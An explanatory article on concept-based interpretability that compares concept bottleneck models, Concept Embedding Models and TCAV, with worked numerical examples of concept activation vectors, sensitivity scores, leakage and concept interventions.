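# Concept Embedding Models and TCAV: how they represent concepts and how they compare for interpretability

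## Concepts, network activations and concept bottleneck models

Concept-based interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that describes the behaviour of neural networks through concepts, which are properties that people can name and label, such as "striped" or "has white wings". Engineers choose how a network learns but not what it learns, and the result is usually a large set of numbers that nobody can read directly. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to find out what models learn and why they behave as they do.

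*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures how sensitive a trained network's predictions are to a concept. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Concept Embedding Model (CEM), a network trained with concept labels from the start. Both methods represent a concept as a vector, or list of numbers. TCAV learns its vector without changing the network or its predictions, whereas CEM changes what the network learns. A result about one method therefore often applies only indirectly to the other.

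### Activations, scores and gradients

A network that names the species of a bird in a photograph receives the photograph as a long list of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The numbers a layer produces for one photograph are that layer's activations. If the layer produces m numbers, its activations form a vector with m entries, which is also a point in m-dimensional space. Image networks often arrange a layer's output as a grid with several channels, which Kim and colleagues flatten into a vector of length width × height × channels.

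The final layer produces one number for each species, called a logit or class score, and the network predicts the species with the highest score. For simplicity, suppose the previous layer has only three activations and the score for "raven" is 2a₁ − a₂ + 0.5a₃. A photograph with activations (2, 0, 1) has a raven score of 4.5.

The gradient of a score is the list of rates at which the score changes as each activation changes. Here it is (2, −1, 0.5) for every photograph, because the formula is a weighted sum. Activations in an earlier layer affect the score through further layers that are not simple weighted sums, so the gradient for that layer differs between photographs. The gradient can also be used to estimate the effect of changing all the activations together. A small step in a given direction changes the score by roughly the length of the step times the dot product of the gradient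 and that direction (multiply entry by entry, then add).

A linear classifier sorts points in such a space into two groups. To train one to detect black wings, a researcher runs photographs of birds with and without black wings through the network and records the activations at one layer. The classifier then learns weights w and a constant b, and labels an activation vector a "black wings" when w · a + b is above zero. The points where the sum equals zero form a flat boundary, called a hyperplane when there are more than three dimensions. The vector w, called the normal vector, is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the black-winged side.

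With w = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and b = −1, the photograph above gets 1.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 1, so it falls on the black-winged side. A small step along w raises the photograph's raven score by 1.6 times the length of the step, since 2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6. TCAV consists largely of these parts, and its concept activation vector is a normal vector like w.

If a classifier can predict wing colour from a layer's activations, those activations contain information about wing colour. The network may not use that information to name the species, however, and Barez and colleagues caution against concluding too much from the presence of information alone.

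### Explaining a trained network or building one around concepts

Methods that draw concept explanations from a trained network are usually called "post-hoc", and methods that build concepts in during training are called "ante-hoc" (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024, *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*). *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes both in one notation, which makes the difference clear. In TCAV, the concept classifier is separate from the network, and the prediction does not pass through it. In an ante-hoc model, the last part of the network computes the prediction from the concept representations.

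Kim and colleagues argue for post-hoc methods partly on practical grounds, because switching to an inherently interpretable model can be burdensome for people who already have a network that works well. The argument for building concepts into the model is that a network trained only to name species may never have learned "black wings" in a form that a linear classifier can recover.

### The concept bottleneck model

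CEM descends from the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) described in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The idea of predicting concepts first and the answer second was already about a decade old, but early versions were less accurate than networks that predict the answer directly from the input. Koh and colleagues revived the idea with modern networks.

A CBM has two parts. The concept encoder, g, turns a photograph x into k predicted concept values. The label predictor, f, turns those values into a species. The whole model is f(g(x)), so the label predictor receives information about the photograph only through the k values. To build a CBM from an ordinary network, an engineer resizes one layer to k units and adds a training penalty whenever a unit's output differs from its concept label. The concept labels are needed only during training, because the trained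 model predicts the concepts itself.

A CBM represents each concept as a single number (a scalar). Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call a CBM Boolean if it rounds that number to 0 or 1, and Fuzzy if it passes on a probability between 0 and 1. Some CBMs pass on the raw logit instead.

The usual test dataset is CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers marked each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, but they often disagreed on details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same labels, even when males and females look different. They then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species, which left 112. Later work, including the CEM paper, reuses these 112 concepts.

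Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts.

- **Independent.** The concept encoder learns from photographs and concept labels, and the label predictor learns separately from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only when the model goes into use.
- **Sequential.** The concept encoder learns first. The label predictor then learns from the encoder's predictions, mistakes included, and can adapt to them.
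- **Joint.** Both parts learn at once, by minimising the error on species plus λ times the error on concepts. With λ at zero the concepts drop out and an ordinary network remains. As λ grows very large, the result approaches sequential training.

| Model, trained on CUB | Species error | Average concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 3.1% |
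| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear classifiers on its activations) |

On birds, the bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat, and joint training recovered most of the loss. On the paper's other task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the ordinary network.

The bottom right figure is one of the few direct comparisons between the two approaches. As in TCAV, Koh and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the ordinary network's activations. These classifiers got concepts wrong almost three times as often as the bottleneck did. The comparison measures how well a linear classifier can read the concepts, which is a precondition for TCAV, but it doesn't test TCAV's sensitivity scores.

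### Concept intervention

The main attraction of a CBM is that a person can correct it. In a concept intervention, someone replaces a wrongly predicted concept value with the right one, and the label predictor recomputes the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give the example of a black bird with a black beak that a model calls a crow. Changing its size from "medium" to "large", with every other concept unchanged, may change the answer to "raven". The intervention also explains the answer by showing which concept it depended on.

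How a person sets a concept's value depends on whether the bottleneck holds probabilities or logits. A probability can be set to 0 or 1. A logit has no obvious "true" value, so Koh and colleagues set it to the 5th percentile of its training values if the concept is absent and to the 95th if it is present. On CUB they also changed related attributes together, because a person looking at a wing reports its colour once rather than answering a separate question about every possible colour.

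In their x-ray experiment, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, not from a doctor. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never errs and all birds of a species have the same concept labels.

The effect of correcting concepts also depends on how the CBM was trained. The independent model performed slightly worse than the others without corrections but better once all the x-ray concepts had been corrected, as expected, because its label predictor had been trained on true concept values. A joint model with λ set too low got slightly worse after correction because its concept units no longer matched the concepts they were supposed to represent.

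An intervention also changes only a value inside the model. Koh and colleagues imagine a dataset in which swelling is correlated with arthritis but does not cause it. Correcting the model's value for "swelling" could still make its arthritis grade more accurate, but a doctor could not use this to predict what would happen if the swelling went down.

### Incomplete concept sets

Labelled concepts often don't contain enough information to determine the answer, although everything so far has assumed that they do. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts that pathologists read from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no concept from a local biopsy records.

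*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez) defines a set of concepts c as complete if, once c is known, the input x adds no further information about the answer y. This is written I(y; x | c) = 0, where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The paper also defines a completeness score, I(y; c) / I(y; c, x), which is the share of the available information about the answer that the concepts carry. The score is 1 for a complete set and 0 for a set that carries no information about the answer.

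A scalar bottleneck loses accuracy when its concept set is incomplete. In their example, an animal classifier has the concepts "fur" and "tail", and cats and dogs have both. If the bottleneck passes on only true-or-false values, the label predictor receives the same input for a cat as for a dog, so it can't learn to tell them apart.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) give an example where the accuracy lost by withholding a concept can be calculated by hand. Three independent yes-or-no concepts are each true half the time, and the answer is "yes" when at least two are true. A model without the third concept can still determine the answer when the other two agree, which happens half the time. When they disagree, the answer depends on the missing concept and the model can only guess, so its best possible accuracy is 75%. Mahinpei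 and colleagues report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. A network given the true labels for the two remaining concepts reached an AUC of 0.875, which matches the value calculated from the same probabilities.

A jointly trained CBM with the same two concepts reached 0.999 accuracy because its concept values were not limited to 0 and 1, and the decimals carried information about the missing concept. This problem is known as leakage, and it means that high accuracy on an incomplete concept set does not prove that a bottleneck works as intended.

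Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also built a more realistic task from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They took the eight attributes that split the photographs most evenly and made each combination a class, giving 2⁸ = 256 classes. The models receive concept labels for only six of the eight. Each setting of those six fits four classes, so the labels don't fully determine the class. If the other two attributes were evenly split and unrelated to the rest, a model that knew only those six attributes would be right at most a quarter of the time. Facial attributes tend to go together, so the real limit is higher.

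The accuracies are consistent with this, though the gaps are modest. On CUB, where the authors regard the 112 concepts as complete, a Fuzzy CBM reached 73.0% accuracy in classifying species, compared with 73.4% for a network without concepts. On CelebA, the Fuzzy CBM reached 25.1%, the network without concepts 26.8%, and a Boolean CBM 24.2%.

A scalar CBM can fail even when its concept set is complete. In one of the paper's synthetic tasks, the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts holds. Both scalar CBMs scored about 51%, roughly chance. The label predictor in these experiments was a single linear layer, and a weighted sum cannot express "exactly one of the two".

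### Hybrid bottlenecks

One remedy for missing concepts is to widen the bottleneck. A hybrid CBM adds unlabelled units to the k units with concept labels, and these extra units can carry any other information that helps with the task. In the CelebA experiment, using 6 labelled and 90 unlabelled units raised accuracy to 30.2%, higher than that of the network without concepts.

The extra unlabelled units make a hybrid CBM harder to control. The label predictor can take most of the information it needs from them, so correcting a labelled unit may barely change the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that interventions on hybrid CBMs had little effect. The extra units also don't reliably learn the missing concept. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one free unit to their three-concept example, it did not consistently match the withheld concept across training runs, and it sometimes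 held information about the two labelled concepts instead. CEM adds capacity differently, by giving each labelled concept a vector, called a concept embedding, in place of a single number.

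## The case for testing a trained network with TCAV

TCAV is for people who already have a trained network and want to know which concepts affect its predictions. For example, a zebra classifier learns from photographs labelled "zebra" and never receives a label for "striped". Kim and colleagues designed TCAV so that users could still test whether stripes raise the classifier's zebra score.

TCAV has four goals. Users should need little or no expertise in machine learning. They should be able to test any concept they can illustrate with examples, including one that nobody had in mind during training. The method should work without retraining or modifying the network. The result should be a single number for a whole class, such as all photographs of zebras, instead of a separate explanation for each photograph.

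Kim and colleagues developed TCAV partly in response to saliency maps, which show how much each pixel of one photograph affects a class score. Someone who wants to know whether ears matter to the "cat" class has to look through the maps of many cats and judge by eye how bright the ears are. Users also can't choose a concept in advance with these maps.

TCAV's clearest advantage over a CBM is that users can choose concepts after the network is trained, whereas a CBM's designer must choose them before training and obtain labels for them. For one TCAV experiment, Kim and colleagues collected just 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. In the instructions for their software, they also stress that they could test an image network for sensitivity to gender and race even though its training data had no labels for either.

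### From examples to a concept activation vector

To test the concept "striped", a user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by the network's activations at a chosen layer. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

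Suppose the chosen layer has only two activations and the classifier learns the weights (3, 4). The weight vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by that length gives the CAV (0.6, 0.8). The CAV is only a direction, so it doesn't include the classifier's constant b, which sets the position of the boundary.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, describe the main methods for finding this direction. The original software defaults to a linear support vector machine, which fits a boundary with a wide gap between the two sets. Logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an example belongs to the concept set, is also common. The simplest method trains no classifier and subtracts the average activations of the random photographs from those of the striped ones. Wenkmann and Garreau found that these methods produce very similar vectors.

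The user can check the classifier on photographs left out of its training. Kim and colleagues treat its accuracy as a lower bound on what a layer has learned. A layer may encode a concept in a form that no flat boundary can separate, so *FastCAV* (2025), a paper on computing CAVs more quickly, goes a little too far in treating poor separation as a sign that the network has not sufficiently learned the concept at that layer.

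Classifiers for simple concepts such as colours were accurate throughout the network, while those for objects and people became more accurate in later layers. This fits older findings that early layers detect simple features such as edges and later layers combine them.

### Conceptual sensitivity and the TCAV score

A network may not use all the information in its activations, so *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encoding a concept from using it. The classifier's accuracy indicates whether the network encodes the concept, and conceptual sensitivity indicates whether the network uses it for a prediction.

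Conceptual sensitivity is the rate at which a class score changes when an image's activations move along the CAV. Let a be the image's activations at the chosen layer, h(a) the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them, and v the CAV. The sensitivity is then

S = lim(ε→0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

where ∇h(a) is the gradient of the zebra score at that layer. A positive S means that a small step in the striped direction raises the zebra score. A negative S means that the step lowers it.

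The TCAV score is the share of a class's images whose sensitivity is positive. Here is the calculation for five zebra photographs and the CAV (0.6, 0.8):

| Photograph | Gradient | Gradient · CAV | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.12 + 0.24 | 0.36 | Yes |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0.1) | −0.3 + 0.08 | −0.22 | No |
| 4 | (0.4, −0.1) | 0.24 − 0.08 | 0.16 | Yes |
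| 5 | (2, −1.6) | 1.2 − 1.28 | −0.08 | No |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/5 = 0.6.

A score near 1 means moving towards the concept raises the class score for almost every image, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. A score near 0 usually means it lowers the class score, but a concept with no effect at all also scores 0, because a sensitivity of exactly zero counts as "not positive". A score of 0.6 is therefore a weak result. It does not mean that stripes account for 60% of the zebra score, or that 60% of the zebras look striped.

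Counting signs discards the size of each effect. Photograph 1's sensitivity is about six times photograph 4's, yet each adds one to the count. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021), which Kim co-wrote, explains that signs are counted because the values have no fixed scale, so nobody knows in advance what counts as a large sensitivity. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a different measure could take magnitude into account. Captum, a library of interpretability tools, offers one alongside the usual score. This measure divides the sum of the positive sensitivities by the sum of the absolute values of all the sensitivities. In the example, that gives 1.52 / 1.82, or about 0.84 instead of 0.6.

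Because TCAV counts signs, a small change in the CAV can also change the score substantially. Photograph 5 has the longest gradient of the five, so its zebra score depends heavily on this layer, but the gradient is almost at a right angle to the CAV. Turning the CAV by less than four degrees, to about (0.65, 0.76), changes this photograph's sensitivity from −0.08 to 0.08. This raises the TCAV score from 0.6 to 0.8, but raises Captum's magnitude score only from 0.84 to 0.87.

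Schnoor and colleagues propose smoothing out such jumps by replacing the yes-or-no count with an S-shaped curve, the cumulative normal distribution, so that a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half. A parameter α controls the curve's steepness. With α set to 5 for illustration, the same small turn of the CAV would move the score from 0.65 to 0.71. In practice, they set the steepness separately for each image, according to how uncertain its sensitivity is.

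Because TCAV ignores the size of the sensitivities, it can also make an irrelevant concept look important. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which the bars were red or green regardless of their orientation. The network classified every test image correctly, so it did not need colour. TCAV still found a significant effect of colour in two of the network's three layers, although the sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation.

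The possible TCAV scores depend on the layer tested. If the class score is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, every image has the same sensitivity to a concept at that layer. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026), which applies TCAV to networks that classify skin lesions, notes that each run's score at such a layer can therefore only be 0 or 1. Earlier layers can give intermediate scores.

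### Repeated runs and the significance test

A linear classifier will produce a CAV even for two sets of random photographs, because the sets will differ in some way, and that CAV will have a TCAV score. To guard against such meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues typically train the CAV 500 times, each time against a new set of random photographs. A meaningful concept should give consistent scores across these runs.

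They then apply a two-sided t-test, which estimates how likely scores like these would be if the true average were 0.5. They divide the significance threshold by two to allow for multiple tests. If the average differs significantly from 0.5 in either direction, they treat the concept as related to the class. Otherwise, they leave the CAV out of their results. In one layer of an image network, "dotted" got a high score for zebras, but they left it out because it failed the test.

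Schrouff and colleagues, who consulted the original authors, report that the released software compares a concept's scores with those of random CAVs instead of a fixed value of 0.5. Random CAVs are trained to separate one set of random photographs from another. The difference can matter if, for example, all the random CAVs share a set that happens to contain many outdoor scenes. Their scores for "zebra" might then average well above 0.5.

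Recent studies use far fewer than 500 runs. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* uses 20 runs per concept and 20 random comparisons, and reports the difference between their average scores. *E-TCAV* (2026), a paper on reducing the computation TCAV needs, uses 30 runs and a two-sided t-test.

With more runs, smaller effects become statistically significant. Suppose the scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 500 runs, the standard error of the average is about 0.009, so an average of 0.53 is significantly different from 0.5. With 20 runs, the standard error is about 0.045, and the average has to reach roughly 0.6. A significant result therefore shows that a direction has a consistent effect, but that effect may be very small. Averaging over runs also helps because a single run's score can be unstable.

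### Relative CAVs

Related concepts often have similar CAVs. For example, striped and dotted photographs both show patterned surfaces, and random photographs mostly don't, so a classifier trained to separate either texture from random photographs may learn to detect patterns in general. Kim and colleagues address this with relative CAVs, which come from a classifier trained to separate two concepts from each other. With more than two concepts, the user trains the classifier to separate one concept from a mixture of the others, such as striped photographs from a mixture of dotted and meshed ones.

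For example, suppose we find directions by subtracting average activations, which are (5, 3) for striped photographs, (5, 1) for dotted ones and (1, 1) for random ones. Subtracting the random average gives an ordinary direction of (4, 2) for "striped" and (4, 0) for "dotted", before scaling to length one. These are only about 27 degrees apart because striped and dotted photographs both have a high first activation. Subtracting the dotted average from the striped one gives the relative direction (0, 2), in which the shared part cancels out.

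Suppose a network's zebra score rises with the first activation alone, so that its gradient is (1, 0). Both ordinary CAVs have positive sensitivities, which suggests that stripes and dots each matter. The relative CAV has a sensitivity of zero, because this network doesn't distinguish between stripes and dots.

Swapping the two concepts in a relative CAV reverses the vector, so their scores add up to 1 if no sensitivity is exactly zero. If "striped" scores 0.9 against "dotted", then "dotted" scores 0.1 against "striped", even if dots on their own would raise the zebra score. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) therefore recommends relative CAVs for finding which of several concepts matters most, but not for deciding whether a concept matters at all.

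### What the method assumes

TCAV represents a concept as one direction in the activations of a chosen layer, so the concept must be roughly linear there. Kim and colleagues based this assumption on earlier research which found that weighted sums of activations often carry meaningful information, but it doesn't hold for every concept. For example, if an activation measures brightness, the concept "unusually lit" covers both very dark and very bright photographs. These lie at opposite ends of the scale, so no single direction leads towards the concept for every photograph.

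The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) warns that TCAV struggles when a network does not separate concepts well, as may happen in shallow networks. Researchers have developed non-linear alternatives, such as concept activation regions, which can have curved boundaries. Yeh and colleagues point out that networks with concepts built in can avoid the linear assumption.

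The examples also have to isolate the concept. If most of the striped photographs show fabric indoors and the random ones show all sorts of scenes, the classifier may learn "fabric" or "indoors" as much as "striped". One precaution is to draw both sets from similar images. For some of its concept sets, the melanoma audit took the concept photographs from a pool of benign lesions and the random photographs from the rest of that pool, so the resulting CAV could not simply point from benign lesions towards melanomas.

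Users can also inspect a CAV by sorting other pictures by how closely their activations align with it. Kim and colleagues made a CAV from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, which suggests that the CAV reflected business clothing. When they sorted pictures of neckties using a CAV for female models, women wearing neckties ranked highest. They present this method as evidence that CAVs match their concepts and as a way to find biases in the pictures used to make them. Both uses are reasonable, but a few top-ranked pictures can't rule out that a CAV also reflects something less visible.

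Yeh and colleagues describe how correlations in the data can make TCAV's results misleading. Suppose a network responds only to whether an animal is black or white, and 90% of the cats in the dataset are white while 90% of the dogs are black. The CAV for "cat" may then lie close to the direction for "white", so "cat" may appear to matter in TCAV's results even though the network uses only colour. Yeh and colleagues conclude that TCAV measures an association between a concept and a prediction, not a causal effect. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes other problems, including CAVs that mix several concepts or depend on where in the image a concept appears.

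Finally, small movements along the CAV have to be meaningful. Sensitivity is a local measure because, as Mucsányi and colleagues explain, TCAV replaces the part of the network above the chosen layer with a linear approximation around each image's activations. That approximation may fail for larger changes, and moving along a CAV may produce a combination of activations that no real photograph would.

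TCAV can also miss a concept whose effect levels off. Suppose the zebra score is 10 times the activation for stripes until the activation reaches 1, then stays at 10. An image of a clearly striped zebra has an activation of 3. Adding more stripes wouldn't change the score, so the sensitivity is zero and the image doesn't count towards the TCAV score. Yet removing all the stripes would lower the zebra score from 10 to 0.

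Schrouff and colleagues discuss this problem, known as gradient saturation, and propose an alternative, integrated conceptual sensitivity. It adds up the concept's effect along a path from a baseline, such as the activations for a black image, to the activations for the photograph. In the zebra example, a path starting from a stripe activation of zero would recover the full 10 points. The result depends on the baseline, which the original method doesn't require.

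Even when all these conditions hold, TCAV tests only the concepts someone thinks of. Yeh and colleagues note that several concepts may each have a mild effect while the main one remains undiscovered. They suggest measuring completeness, the share of the network's accuracy above chance that remains when predictions can use only the activations' projections onto the concept vectors. For example, a network might check whether an odd number of features are present, where the features are independent and each is present half the time. Completeness is 1 with all the features but falls to 0 if one is left out, because predictions from the rest are no better than guessing.

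### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues first applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used image classifiers. They tested colours, textures, objects, gender and race, none of which were among the networks' classes. Many results matched common sense. Red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. In every layer where the zebra CAVs passed the significance test, "striped" ranked above the other textures.

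Other results suggested biases. The "female" concept was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the results for "ping-pong ball" supported an earlier finding that the class was associated with a particular race. TCAV can measure such a link but does not show where it came from. Green also scored high for fire engines. Mucsányi and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards countries that have green fire engines, but trees in the background could also explain it.

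The dumbbell experiment tested whether TCAV could work with very few examples. Other researchers had generated images that strongly activated a network's dumbbell unit, and the images showed an arm attached to the dumbbell. This suggested that the network had learned the two together, but that was only a visual impression. Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures for each of several concepts and found that "arms" mattered more to the network's dumbbell predictions than the other concepts, such as bolo ties.

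Agreement with human expectations is limited evidence that an explanation is correct, because a network may not use the features people expect. Mucsányi and colleagues make this point about explanation methods in general. Someone who accepts the zebra result because zebras have stripes could accept the same result for a network that recognises zebras by their surroundings.

Kim and colleagues therefore designed an experiment to estimate independently what the networks used. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption on each. They trained four networks on versions of this dataset with different amounts of caption noise. Without noise, every cab had the caption "cab". At 30% noise, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word. A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption, or do both.

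To estimate whether a network relied on the object or the caption, the researchers tested it on pictures without captions. It should still do well if it had learned to recognise the object, but badly if it had relied on the captions. They made one set of CAVs from the pictures of each class, and another from captioned pictures with all the pixels outside the caption shuffled.

The TCAV scores closely matched this benchmark. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the picture concept scored high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture concept both rose as the captions became noisier. Kim and colleagues also used two of the noise levels to test how well 50 people could interpret saliency maps.

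This is the strongest evidence in the original paper, because the benchmark does not depend on anyone's intuition about what the networks should use. The benchmark is still approximate, since accuracy without captions shows whether a network can classify from the picture alone, not how much it relied on the caption when both were present. The test was also easy in some respects, because a caption occupies its own part of the image and doesn't blend into the object as stripes do.

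In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues made adversarial images, which contain subtle changes designed to make a network misclassify them. They made one set from random noise and the other from photographs without zebras, and the network classified at least 99% of each set as zebras. The TCAV scores for "striped" had a different distribution for these images than for real zebra photographs. They suggested that such differences might help to detect attacks, but said they might not be enough to build a defence.

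The last experiment used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Its grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe). Doctors grade the disease by looking for signs such as microaneurysms and scars from laser treatment, so Kim and colleagues used these signs as concepts. For grade 4, the signs that doctors consider relevant had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant one had a low score.

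The results for grade 1 were less reassuring. The sign labeled HMA in the paper had a relatively high score, although it is more typical of grade 2. This matched a known error, in which the network often gave grade 2 to patients with grade 1 disease. The doctor consulted for the paper said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight for grade 1.

Her response shows a doctor understanding a result and connecting it to a specific mistake, as Kim and colleagues hoped TCAV would allow. But it is one expert's opinion, and the experiment did not test whether reducing the weight of HMA would have corrected the grades. The original method also gave her no way to reduce that weight, though later researchers have used CAVs to edit models.

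All these experiments used images, but the procedure works for any network with activations and gradients. Yeh and colleagues list later studies that found the "eye" of a storm important in a network that recognises Category 4 cyclones, and certain drugs important in one that predicts acute kidney injury from patient records. Wenkmann and Garreau applied TCAV to a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They took the concepts "male" and "female" from a column of the data, so they did not need to collect examples.

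## The case for building concepts into the network with CEM

TCAV works only if the network has learned a concept in a form a linear classifier can find, whereas a CBM is trained to learn its concepts. Scalar CBMs lose accuracy when the concept set is incomplete, and hybrid CBMs respond poorly when a person corrects a concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed CEM to avoid both problems.

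Incomplete concept sets are common in practice. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that labelling many concepts on every training example is expensive, and that listing every concept a task will need in advance is hard. Missing concepts can greatly reduce accuracy. An independently trained CBM with labels for only 22 of the 112 bird concepts named the species correctly 47.6% of the time, while a hybrid CBM with 500 extra units reached 73.3%.

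CEM also widens the bottleneck, but it assigns the extra numbers to the labelled concepts. For example, it might use a vector of 16 numbers for "has white wings" and another 16 for "has a hooked beak".

### From a photograph to a prediction

An image network first turns the photograph into a short vector h, which all the concepts share. In the bird and face experiments, this network was a pretrained ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, and h had 16 entries.

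Each concept then has two small layers of its own. One turns h into a vector c⁺, which represents the concept as present, and the other turns h into a vector c⁻, which represents it as absent:

c⁺ = a(W⁺h + b⁺)

c⁻ = a(W⁻h + b⁻)

The network learns the weights W⁺ and W⁻ and the constants b⁺ and b⁻. The function a is a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. CEM computes both vectors for every photograph, so even a photograph of a bird with black wings gets a c⁺ for "has white wings".

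A scoring function uses the two vectors to estimate the probability p that the concept is present. It joins them into one list, takes a weighted sum, adds a constant and converts the result z into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). If z is −2.2, p is about 0.1. All concepts share the same scoring function, which has only 33 learned values when each vector has 16 numbers (32 weights and the constant). Each concept's layers therefore have to produce vectors that work with this shared function.

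The concept embedding is a mixture of the two vectors, weighted by the probability:

ĉ = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

CEM concatenates all the concept embeddings and passes them to the label predictor. With 112 bird concepts and 16 numbers per concept, the bottleneck has 1,792 numbers, compared with 112 in a scalar CBM. The label predictor is a single linear layer, so each species score is a weighted sum of those numbers. As in a CBM, the concept probabilities serve as the explanation of the answer.

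Here is the calculation for one concept, "has white wings", with vectors of only two numbers. Suppose a photograph gives c⁺ = (1.0, 0.2) and c⁻ = (−0.4, 0.6), and the scoring function gives p = 0.1. The embedding is then

0.1 × (1.0, 0.2) + 0.9 × (−0.4, 0.6) = (−0.26, 0.56)

If the label predictor's weights for one species are (2, 1), the concept contributes 2 × (−0.26) + 0.56 = 0.04 to that species' score. If a birdwatcher sees that the wings are white and sets p to 1, the embedding becomes c⁺ and the contribution rises to 2 × 1.0 + 0.2 = 2.2. Setting p to 0 instead would lower the contribution from 0.04 to −0.2.

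In a scalar CBM with a linear label predictor, a concept known to be present adds the same amount to a species' score in every photograph. In CEM the amount varies, because c⁺ depends on the photograph. If another white-winged bird gives c⁺ = (0.5, 0.4), the concept adds 1.4 to the score instead of 2.2. CEM can therefore give different labels to two animals with identical concept probabilities, such as a cat and a dog that both have fur and a tail. It also means that someone who reads only the list of concepts sees only part of the label predictor's input.

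### Joint training and RandInt

CEM learns to predict the concepts and the answer together by minimising the error on the answer plus α times the error on the concepts. Both errors are cross-entropies, meaning minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. For a bird with white wings, a predicted probability of 0.1 for "white wings" gives an error of −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, while a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.1. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set α to 5 for the bird task and to 1 for their other tasks.

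During training, the mixture can cause the wrong vector to learn most from a photograph. Feedback from the task reaches c⁺ in proportion to p and c⁻ in proportion to 1 − p. In the example, the wings are white but p is 0.1, so nine-tenths of the feedback that passes through the mixture would go to c⁻, the vector for birds whose wings are not white.

RandInt, short for random intervention, addresses this by simulating corrections during training. For each concept in each training example, it has a 0.25 probability of replacing p with the true label. When it sets p to 1 for the white-winged bird, only c⁺ receives task feedback. The replacement also stops the task from influencing p through that concept, but the concept labels still train both vectors. After training, CEM uses its own probabilities unless a person changes them.

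A scalar CBM gains less from the same procedure. Replacing its single number removes everything the photograph contributed to that unit, whereas CEM's c⁺ still comes from the photograph and can keep improving. The value of 0.25 came from an experiment on the birds. Higher values slightly reduced accuracy when no corrections were made, and the benefit to corrections levelled off at around 0.25.

RandInt may matter as much as the two vectors. Espinosa Zarlenga, first author on the CEM paper, now interprets it as an indirect way of minimising the task error when every concept has its true value. With 22 bird concepts, a CEM trained without RandInt hardly responded to corrections. When the training objective included this task error directly, even the hybrid CBM with 500 free units responded well to corrections. The hybrid design's unresponsiveness therefore depended on how it was trained, which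 weakens the original argument for CEM.

On the bird and face tasks, CEM took only slightly longer to train than a scalar CBM. Each pass through the training data took less than 10% longer, and CEM did not need significantly more passes.

### What the method assumes

Like a CBM, CEM needs someone to choose and label its concepts before training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that these labels can cost as much as the task labels.

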